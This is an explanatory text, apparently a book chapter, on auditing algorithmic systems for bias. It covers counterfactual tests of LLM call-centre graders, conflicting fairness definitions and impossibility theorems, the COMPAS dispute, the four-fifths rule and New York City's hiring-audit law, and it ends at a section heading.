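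A bias test can be run without knowing the correct answers. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a study from the call-centre software company Observe.AI, tested 18 language models that grade call-centre workers. The models read a transcript and answer questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and the grades can affect pay and promotion. The researchers used 3,000 real transcripts to make counterfactual pairs, in which only one detail differed, such as the worker's name, and counted how often a model's yes-or-no answer changed. They needed human-labelled answers only to measure accuracy.

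The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Those averages cover 13 kinds of change, and many of them have nothing to do with protected characteristics. The biggest effect came from adding notes from earlier coaching, which flipped 16.4% of answers. The changes that signalled a group had smaller effects:

| Change to the worker's identity | Answers that flipped, average of 18 models |
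|---|---|
| Gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Ethnicity, by name and language (such as a few Spanish words) | 9.7% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.3% |
| Religion, by name and language (such as "God bless") | 9.2% |
| No change, same transcript again | 3.8% |

The last row shows how often the models flipped their answers when the transcript was unaltered. Changing only a name raised that rate by between two and three percentage points on average. DeepSeek R1 flipped 10.9% of the time in the bias tests and 9.0% of the time on unaltered transcripts, so most of its flips may be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped almost as often in the bias tests, 10.6% of the time, but never on an unaltered transcript.

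A flip rate also doesn't show which group benefits. Suppose that 7 of 100 pairs flip when the worker's gender changes, 4 in the woman's favour and 3 in the man's. Women then pass only one percentage point more often than men. The study's main measures show that signs of identity changed the grades, but not that any group did worse. A worker who lost a bonus because of a name would still have a grievance, even if gains and losses cancelled out across the workforce.

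Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that fairness does not track accuracy. This holds for models in the middle of their range. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini (83% against 81%) but changed its judgement more often when a name was changed (8.5% against 6.3%). At the extremes, represented by Claude 4 Sonnet (93% accurate) and Llama 3.2 3B (66%), higher accuracy did go with fewer changed judgements. Accuracy is therefore some guide to whether a model's judgements will stay the same when a name changes, but it is not reliable for choosing between models of similar quality.

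### Finding out who belongs to which group

A performance tester can score the CV tool without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity, but a bias assessor needs that information to compare groups. The health-care algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because the hospital had recorded patients' own descriptions of their race. If the hospital had deleted those records in an attempt to be fair, the bias would have remained and nobody could have measured it.

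Many organisations have no such records. An employer might never ask applicants about ethnicity, and some applicants decline to answer when asked. Assessors sometimes guess from names or postcodes instead, but wrong guesses tend to hide bias. In the earlier example, the tool selected 38% of the 600 applicants in group A and 24% of the 400 in group B. If an assessor puts a random 10% of each group into the other, the measured rates become 37% and 26%, and the gap shrinks from 14 points to 11.

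Testing with invented names, as in Webster's audit, requires no one's personal data. But a name also suggests a social class, a region and a generation, so the test measures the reaction to all of these together. The assessor must be able to submit made-up cases, and the results can't show how real applicants fared.

European data protection law treats some of the information needed to assess bias, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, as special-category data, which organisations may not normally process. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, which are easier to use. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception to this ban for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider may use special-category data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must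 secure the data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

That exception covered providers of high-risk systems, but not an employer that bought one and wanted to check it on its own applicants. In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed moving the exception into a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Parliament and the member states can change such proposals before they become law, so whether the wider permission applies depends on the final wording of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

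### Deciding which differences matter

The call-centre study counted a flip as unfair when the worker's expressions of sympathy became more intense. An employer might disagree, since sympathy for an upset customer could be part of the job. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had to decide which details should make no difference before they could count unfair flips. Few people would dispute that the worker's name should make no difference, but reasonable people could disagree about politeness or formality.

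The health-care case involved a similar choice. One purpose of the programme was to save money, and a manager who cared only about that could say the score worked as intended. Calling the score biased assumes that places in the programme should go to the sickest patients. That assumption is widely shared, and the programme's stated purpose supports it, but it doesn't come from the data.

Performance testing also involves value judgements, such as how many good applicants an employer is willing to lose. The employer bears much of that loss itself. When groups fare differently, most of the harm falls on people who had no say. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) therefore treats fairness as a judgement about how benefits and harms fall on people, not as a property of predictions. Rejecting a qualified applicant may do more harm to someone from a disadvantaged group, who has fewer alternatives, so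 equal error rates can still produce unequal harm.

Asking the people affected doesn't necessarily produce a measure. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports on discussions with people involved in Kiva, a platform for small loans. Most of them found it hard to say what would help them evaluate fairness, because definitions vary so much. One wondered whether treating every loan the same would be unfair to borrowers, given that the loans are not the same. (Some definitions also conflict mathematically, as the next section explains.)

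### The case for treating fairness as performance

Some researchers think this contrast is overdrawn. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Meta (2022) propose measuring fairness with a set of performance tests, each on a different population. Anyone with a stake in a system, such as its developer, a campaign group or a journalist, collects examples that matter to them and sets a pass mark. The system is fair with respect to a collection of these "stress tests" if it passes them all. The researchers want people to respond to every claim of fairness by asking "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

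Lopez-Paz and colleagues base their case partly on real complaints. Nikon cameras displayed blink warnings for Asian people whose eyes were open. Amazon's experimental recruiting system passed over highly qualified women. Speech recognition did worse on some accents. Each of these is poor performance on an identifiable set of examples, and testing on those examples, such as open-eyed Asian faces or the CVs of strong female candidates, would have caught the problem. They also argue that developers can game a fixed fairness formula. For example, deciding each case by coin toss gives every group the same outcomes on average. Cheating is much harder on outside examples that the developer has never seen.

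The proposal deals well with tools that treat everyone equally badly. A coin toss would fail almost any of the tests, and Grok 3 would fail one made of mismatched résumés. The proposal can also handle biased reference answers, because whoever builds a test may use better ones. A test of software that predicts reoffending, for example, could use records of actual offences instead of arrests. The system doesn't need to know anyone's group, though a campaigner who collects women's CVs has to know that they came from women.

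Pass marks, however, can't show how far apart two groups are. If the mark is 85%, a tool that is right about 99% of men and 86% of women passes both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that some complaints are about unequal outcomes and that checking these means comparing two or more datasets. One of their examples is a finding that White residents were twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. No individual neighbourhood has a correct answer against which to test the company's decision. Their framework lets a tester use a fairness metric in place of accuracy, which would catch such gaps, but this again relies on comparing groups, which the proposal was meant to make less central.

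The paper also calls for stress tests to contain only real examples, so that nobody can rig a result with fabricated ones. A strict reading of this rule would exclude Webster's invented résumés and the edited call transcripts, which are among the best ways to isolate the effect of a name. Outsiders often can't run such tests anyway. For example, the paper points out that few people can query the system a bank uses to decide on loans.

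This approach still requires value judgements, but they are made in choosing the examples and pass marks, where more people can take part. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately offer no way to combine the results into one score, so if a system passes the developer's tests and fails a campaign group's, someone has to decide whether to use it. The approach works well for finding groups that a system serves badly, but an assessor would still need to compare the groups with one another and ask who produced the reference answers.

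| | Performance test | Bias assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system do the task well enough? | Does it treat groups differently, and is the difference acceptable? |
| Data | A random sample of the cases it will meet | The same, plus each person's group, or pairs of cases that differ only in a sign of group |
| Reference | Correct answers | Results for another group or for the paired case; if it uses correct answers, a check that they aren't biased |
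| Result | A score and its interval, set against a requirement | A gap or ratio and its interval, judged under a stated definition of fairness |
| Typical error | A good average hides failures on some kinds of case | No gap appears, because the reference has the same bias or the tool treats everyone badly |

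## Definitions of fairness and why they cannot all be met

The screening tool in the earlier example had the same true and false positive rates in both groups, so its vendor could reasonably call it fair. A critic could call it unfair because it selected a smaller share of group B, and those it selected from group B were less often suitable. Both have the figures right but are using different definitions of fairness.

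### Five definitions

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, most of which fall into five families. In the formulas below, G is a person's group (a or b), Y is 1 if the person is truly suitable and 0 if not, T is 1 if the tool selects them, and S is their score. P(T = 1 | G = a) means the probability that the tool selects someone, given that they belong to group a.

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, means that

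P(T = 1 | G = a) = P(T = 1 | G = b)

An auditor can check this definition using only the decisions and each person's group, without knowing who was suitable, which makes it practical in hiring. The four-fifths rule in US employment audits is a looser version of it. However, a tool can meet the definition by picking the best 30% of group A and a random 30% of group B. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, object that a court could satisfy it by locking up women who pose no danger, so that men and women go free in the same proportion.

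Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, means that

P(T = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(T = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for y = 1 and y = 0

This compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. The auditor needs an unbiased correct answer for everyone, including the people the tool rejected. A critic can object that selection predicts y = 1 less reliably in one group than in the other, as it did with the screening tool. A developer can meet this definition by adding random mistakes to decisions about the group the tool serves better, which helps nobody in the other group.

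Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, turns the condition round:

P(Y = 1 | T = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, G = b)

Here the auditor needs right answers only for the people selected, and an employer eventually has those. Calibration asks for the same thing at every score s, not just among the people selected:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A stricter version requires both sides to equal s, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are suitable. A tool can be calibrated in this sense without using any information from the CVs. Suppose it gives everyone in group A a score of 0.4 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, which are the groups' base rates. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.3, the tool selects everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

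Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. For any two applicants x and x′,

|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d measures how different the two are for the purposes of the job. The auditor needs neither groups nor right answers, and for some models a mathematician can prove that the property holds. But someone has to supply d, and most of the argument about fairness then moves there. Berk and colleagues point out that if d is the ordinary distance between two rows of data, the result depends on the units, so experience recorded in months counts for twelve times as much as experience recorded in years. And if d counts unbroken employment, a woman returning from maternity leave is "different" from a man with the same skills, and the tool may score her lower.

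Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision had the person belonged to the other group. For someone in group a with the characteristics x,

P(Tₐ = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(T_b = 1 | X = x, G = a)

where Tₐ is the tool's decision about them as they are, and T_b is the decision it would have made had they belonged to group b. This goes further than a counterfactual pair, in which the tester changes only a name. Had an applicant been a man, his schooling and his career breaks might have been different too. The auditor therefore needs a causal model of what group membership affects. If one analyst thinks that being a woman causes career breaks and another thinks the two are unrelated, a tool that penalises breaks can fail the first analyst's test and pass the second's, on the same data. The assumptions in such models often can't be tested, and wrong ones can lead to wrong conclusions, as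 Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe (now Equivant) that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

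| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Marked higher risk | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| No new arrest, but marked higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but marked low risk (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
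| Marked higher risk, and had a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labeled Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe responded by citing the predictive values, which measure how likely a defendant labeled "higher risk" is to reoffend. A judge who sees the label wants to know this likelihood, and it was roughly the same for both races (the four-point gap is about as large as its margin of error). Northpointe called the error-rate gap a natural consequence of applying an unbiased score to groups with different distributions of scores.

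ProPublica replied that a score can look unbiased to the judge and biased to the defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being marked higher risk anyway, which was 45% for Black defendants. This is easy to confuse with the share of Black defendants marked higher risk who had no new arrest, which was 37%. ProPublica made this mistake in its reply, describing the 45% as a share of the Black defendants marked higher risk.

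A mistake in assembling ProPublica's data also raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This inflated the predictive values but barely changed the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

By the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS on race, the score as used in Broward County was unfair to women, though this got less attention. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with high scores (8 to 10) reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Equal error rates are also a problematic standard when comparing men and women. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than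 between races.

*Reevaluating COMPAS* takes up another test, which Eva proposed in 2022. Eva argues that scores can mean the same thing in both groups and still be unfair, and that fairness also requires the gap between the groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. As a rough check using the table, the base rates are 12 points apart, but the shares marked higher risk are 24 points apart.

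### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

A few lines of algebra show that Northpointe could not have equalized COMPAS's error rates while keeping its predictive values equal, unless COMPAS had become a near-perfect predictor.

Take N people with a base rate of p. The tool correctly flags p × TPR × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of true negatives, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

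FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain the COMPAS results. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 80% in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so there are 500 positives and the tool flags 400 of them. Since those 400 are 80% of everyone flagged, the tool also flags 100 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, the base rate is 20%, so the tool flags 160 of the 200 positives and 40 of the 800 negatives, a false positive rate of 5%. Negatives in the first group are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the tool finds the same share of positives in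 both groups and its flags are equally likely to be correct.

The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (63%) and true positive rate (72%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white base rate of 39% would have produced a false positive rate of 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap, from 27% down to the actual white rate of 23%, came from COMPAS performing differently in the two groups.

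Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the tool selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

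The equation leaves one loophole. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group, even if it misses half of the positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result about scores that closes it. They set three conditions:

- calibration within each group, in the strict sense that a fraction s of the people with score s are positives
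- the same average score for negatives in both groups
- the same average score for positives in both groups

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate p. Call the average score of negatives x and the average score of positives y. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

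x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 40% and 20%, x has to equal both two-thirds of (1 − y) and a quarter of (1 − y). That is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the system predicts perfectly, giving every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for telling positives from negatives.

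The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a neural network, a points table or a judge's intuition, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict. Dropping one of the three conditions also helps less than one might hope. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that a calibrated classifier can match the groups on one measure of error, but can match them on a second only if it predicts perfectly.

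The conflict is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests found in the 1970s that their definitions of fairness were incompatible. It also gives a general result for scores: when base rates differ between two groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions. The groups can have the same distribution of scores, the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, or the same meaning for each score.

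Their main theorem shows that if the two groups' data differ at all, a tool will violate some criterion however many others it satisfies, even when base rates are equal. This is correct, but it proves less about fairness than the paper suggests, because a "criterion" in the theorem can be almost any comparison of averages between the groups. The violated one might concern something harmless, such as the typical length of a CV. A regulator can still decide that three criteria matter and test a tool against them.

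The choice of which definition to give up can affect how long people spend in prison. Chouldechova considers a court that adds a fixed amount of time to the sentence of everyone marked higher risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and an extra 12 months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

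### Settling for nearly equal

Few practitioners insist that two rates match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens if a gap of a few points is acceptable. It used a computer to count the combinations of error rates and predictive values, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy the algebra for two groups. There were 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

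A change to the earlier hiring example shows this. Suppose the tool passes 16 of the 320 unsuitable applicants in group B instead of 32, and nothing else changes.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| Selection rate | 38% | 20% | 18 points |

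If differences of up to five points count as equal, the tool now has equal error rates and equal predictive value, although the base rates are 40% and 20%. But an unsuitable person in group A is still twice as likely to be selected as one in group B, because when rates are small, a gap of less than five points can still double the rate. The gap in selection rates has also grown, from 14 points to 18. And the vendor has to halve the mistakes in group B without losing any suitable applicants, which may not be possible with the information in a CV.

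Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data have the same limitation. For 16 prediction tasks from five datasets, they looked for lists of people that would satisfy the criteria together without lowering the predictive value. Often they found such lists at any length. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, they found none, even though the gap was only six points. Solutions are scarcer when base rates are far from 50%. The program that built the lists always had access to the true outcomes, so the experiments show that a nearly fair model is mathematically possible, but not that a developer who must predict the outcomes could train one.

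Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must approach each other or the predictions must approach perfection. This does not contradict Bell and colleagues, whose tolerances of five or ten points are not close to zero. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs, which is plausible when base-rate gaps are moderate and tolerances are generous. COMPAS as it stood would still have exceeded such tolerances, because its false positive rates were more than 20 points apart.

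*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes another way to avoid the conflict, which is to require calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both conditions can hold because they apply to different outputs. But Chouldechova's equation implies that the decisions will still have unequal predictive values.

### Doubting the base rates

The conflict arises because base rates differ between groups, and in criminal justice nobody observes the true rates. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but the data record arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

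Fogliato and colleagues tested what would happen to the COMPAS gaps if the true reoffending rates were equal and white defendants were simply caught less often. They found that the gaps grow rather than vanish under most assumptions about who the uncaught offenders are.

Equal base rates make it possible for a score to satisfy every definition of fairness, but they don't mean that COMPAS does. Suppose that about 295 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest in ProPublica's data did reoffend, which would raise the white base rate to 51%, equal to the Black rate. If COMPAS marked them higher risk as often as it marked the others with no arrest, 23% of the time, then it marked about 226 of them lower risk. The white false negative rate would rise from 48% to 54%, against 28% for Black defendants, and the gap in false positive rates would not change.

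Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the same doubt to the argument that fairness makes predictions less accurate. If accuracy is measured against arrest records and arrests are biased, a fairness constraint that lowers measured accuracy may bring the predictions closer to actual behaviour. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, since reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. That is a good reason to distrust the 51% and the 39%, but the true gap remains unknown, and assuming it is zero is also a guess.

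Researchers can reduce the guesswork. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys of victims and drug users to estimate the share of crimes that lead to an arrest in each group, then divides the number of arrests by that share. If a group has 30 arrests and one in ten of its crimes leads to an arrest, the estimate is 300 crimes. If one in twenty does, the estimate is 600. Any errors in the surveys carry over into these estimates.

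How much this reply matters depends on the field. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls biased outcome data perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but notes that a lender trying to predict missed payments can observe them directly. The lender still doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have paid. Where outcome data are suspect, equal selection rates have an advantage because they can be checked without those data. In tests on real datasets with deliberately corrupted labels, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that decision thresholds set for equal selection rates shifted less than those set for equal error rates.

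Base rates can also change. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) study people who choose whether to comply with a rule, knowing how a system will classify them. Their scheme first equalises the error rates, then adjusts each group's rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. This makes the base rates equal, so the predictive values match as well. However, two people who receive the same decision can face different fines because of their group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines scaled to income, which many people accept, but fines scaled to race would be received very differently. The scheme also doesn't work where people don't choose the outcome, as with illness.

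### Choosing a definition

When a tool can't satisfy every definition, someone has to choose among them, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) concludes that the choice has to be argued for each application. Sometimes the law settles part of it. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where a law or regulation may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The choice also depends on how the decision affects people. If a "higher risk" label leads to jail, a false positive harms the person labelled, but if it leads to extra tutoring, as in a school example from Bell and colleagues, the pupils harmed are those the tool misses, so the false negative rate is the natural measure to compare.

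However, the context often doesn't settle which definition to use. The judge and the defendant in the COMPAS dispute were in the same courtroom, and each had a legitimate reason to care about a different number. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that this whole debate is too narrow. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed yet. Narayanan treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints for a developer to satisfy. How strongly to correct a disparity is a question of values and has to be settled politically.

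That argument is persuasive about what a metric can't do. But anyone using a metric as a diagnostic still has to choose what to measure, and people who disagree about that choice will keep disagreeing about the result, as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

No one can therefore check the claim that a system is fair until the person making it defines fairness. The vendor of the screening tool could say that, among this year's applicants whom experienced recruiters judge suitable, the tool selects women and men at rates within five percentage points of each other. An auditor who has the tool's decisions, the recruiters' judgements and each applicant's sex can check whether that is true. A critic can accept the result and still argue that the vendor should have compared selection rates among all applicants.

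## Statistical bias audits of systems that make decisions

Auditors usually check a vendor's claim about groups by collecting the tool's past decisions, sorting them by group and comparing the rates. This audit doesn't examine how the model works internally, so it works as well for a neural network as for a points table.

### From a decision to a report

The auditor first has to specify which decision the audit covers. In a hiring audit, "selected" could mean that the tool passed an applicant to a recruiter, that the recruiter offered an interview or that the employer hired the applicant, and the rates can differ at each stage. The auditor then has to choose which groups to compare. American audits normally use the sex, race and ethnicity categories that large employers already use to report their workforce to the federal government. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results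 can unintentionally pick the comparison that shows a gap or the one that hides it.

Next the auditor obtains the outcomes, ideally one row per applicant with the decision, the applicant's group, the job and the date. An audit of error rates also needs the correct answer in each row. The auditor then computes a rate for each group, and the ratio or difference between the rates. The earlier hiring example, with rates of 38% and 24%, had an impact ratio of 0.63 and a gap of 14 percentage points.

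A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap between groups' rates at least as large as the one observed. The audit report should give the counts behind every rate, the source of the data and the number of people with no recorded group.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have a rule of thumb for the size of the gap, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. A selection procedure deserves scrutiny for "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a two-part version, in which the impact ratio must be below 0.8 and the gap must also be statistically significant. The test statistic is

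z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the share selected from both groups together. If the tool really selected both groups at the same rate, z would be further from zero than 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cut-off.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
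|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 38% and 24% | 0.63 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 60 and 40 | 38% and 25% | 0.65 | 1.4 | No, could be chance |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 60% and 57% | 0.95 | 4.3 | No, gap too small |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 95% and 80% | 0.84 | 10.1 | No, ratio above 0.8 |

The tool in the last row rejects 20% of one group and 5% of the other, four times the rate, yet it passes because the test uses the ratio of selection rates, 80% to 95%. When a tool selects nearly everyone, the auditor should also compare rejection rates.

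Failing both parts also doesn't prove that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the significance test only rules out equal rates. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 100 applicants from one group and 180 of 300 from another. The ratio is 0.75 and z is 3.6, so the tool fails both parts. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.66 to 0.86, so the true ratio could be above 0.8.

A finding of adverse impact can start an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order from President Trump put the theory of liability based on adverse impact under scrutiny, with unclear effects on employment law.

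### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and was the first law in the nation to do so, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it under a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees up for promotion, only if an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer need not provide one, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*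 (2023).

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The rule leaves out age and disability. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. For example, if an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one has almost nobody in the top 5%.

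The rule sets no pass mark and requires no significance test. Its worked example shows why a test would help. The example has 2,571 invented applicants, including 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7. Their impact ratio against White men, the most selected group, is 0.789. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The difference in selection rates between the two groups is not statistically significant (z = 0.9). An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the category's number of applicants and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios but gives the smallest groups the least attention.

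DCWP applies the law to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors has no duty to audit. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Because outsiders can't easily tell how an employer uses a score, nobody knows how many of the others were breaking the law.

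In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

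DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Cunningham and Witt (2026) confirmed in August that the law remains in force. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to enforce more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. It is not yet clear how much of that effort will go into hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

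### How pooling hides a gap

In the rule's worked example, the vendor hands the auditor data from several employers, and the auditor adds them all together. Pooling gives bigger samples, but it can hide a gap completely. Suppose a tool screens for two positions:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
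| Both positions | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Group B does worse than group A in each position but better overall, because three-quarters of group B applied for position 1, where the tool selects most people, and three-quarters of group A applied for position 2, where it rejects most people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also produce a gap between groups when their selection rates are equal within each position. With the same numbers of applicants, suppose the tool selects 30% of both groups for position 1 and 60% of both for position 2. The pooled rates are then 52.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.71.

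Splitting the data, however, can make gaps harder to detect. In the table, z is 3.6 for position 1 but only 1.8 for position 2, so the second gap is not significant, even though the ratio is identical. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard statistical method, addresses this by adding up the shortfalls across positions. If the tool had treated the groups alike within each position, it would have selected 65% of each group for position 1 and 37.5% for position 2, and group B would have had 232.5 selections instead of 210. The total shortfall of 22.5 gives a z of 3.8. The test uses all 800 applicants without comparing people who applied for different jobs. Its weakness is that a shortfall in one position can cancel an excess in another.

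### Four million applications to one vendor

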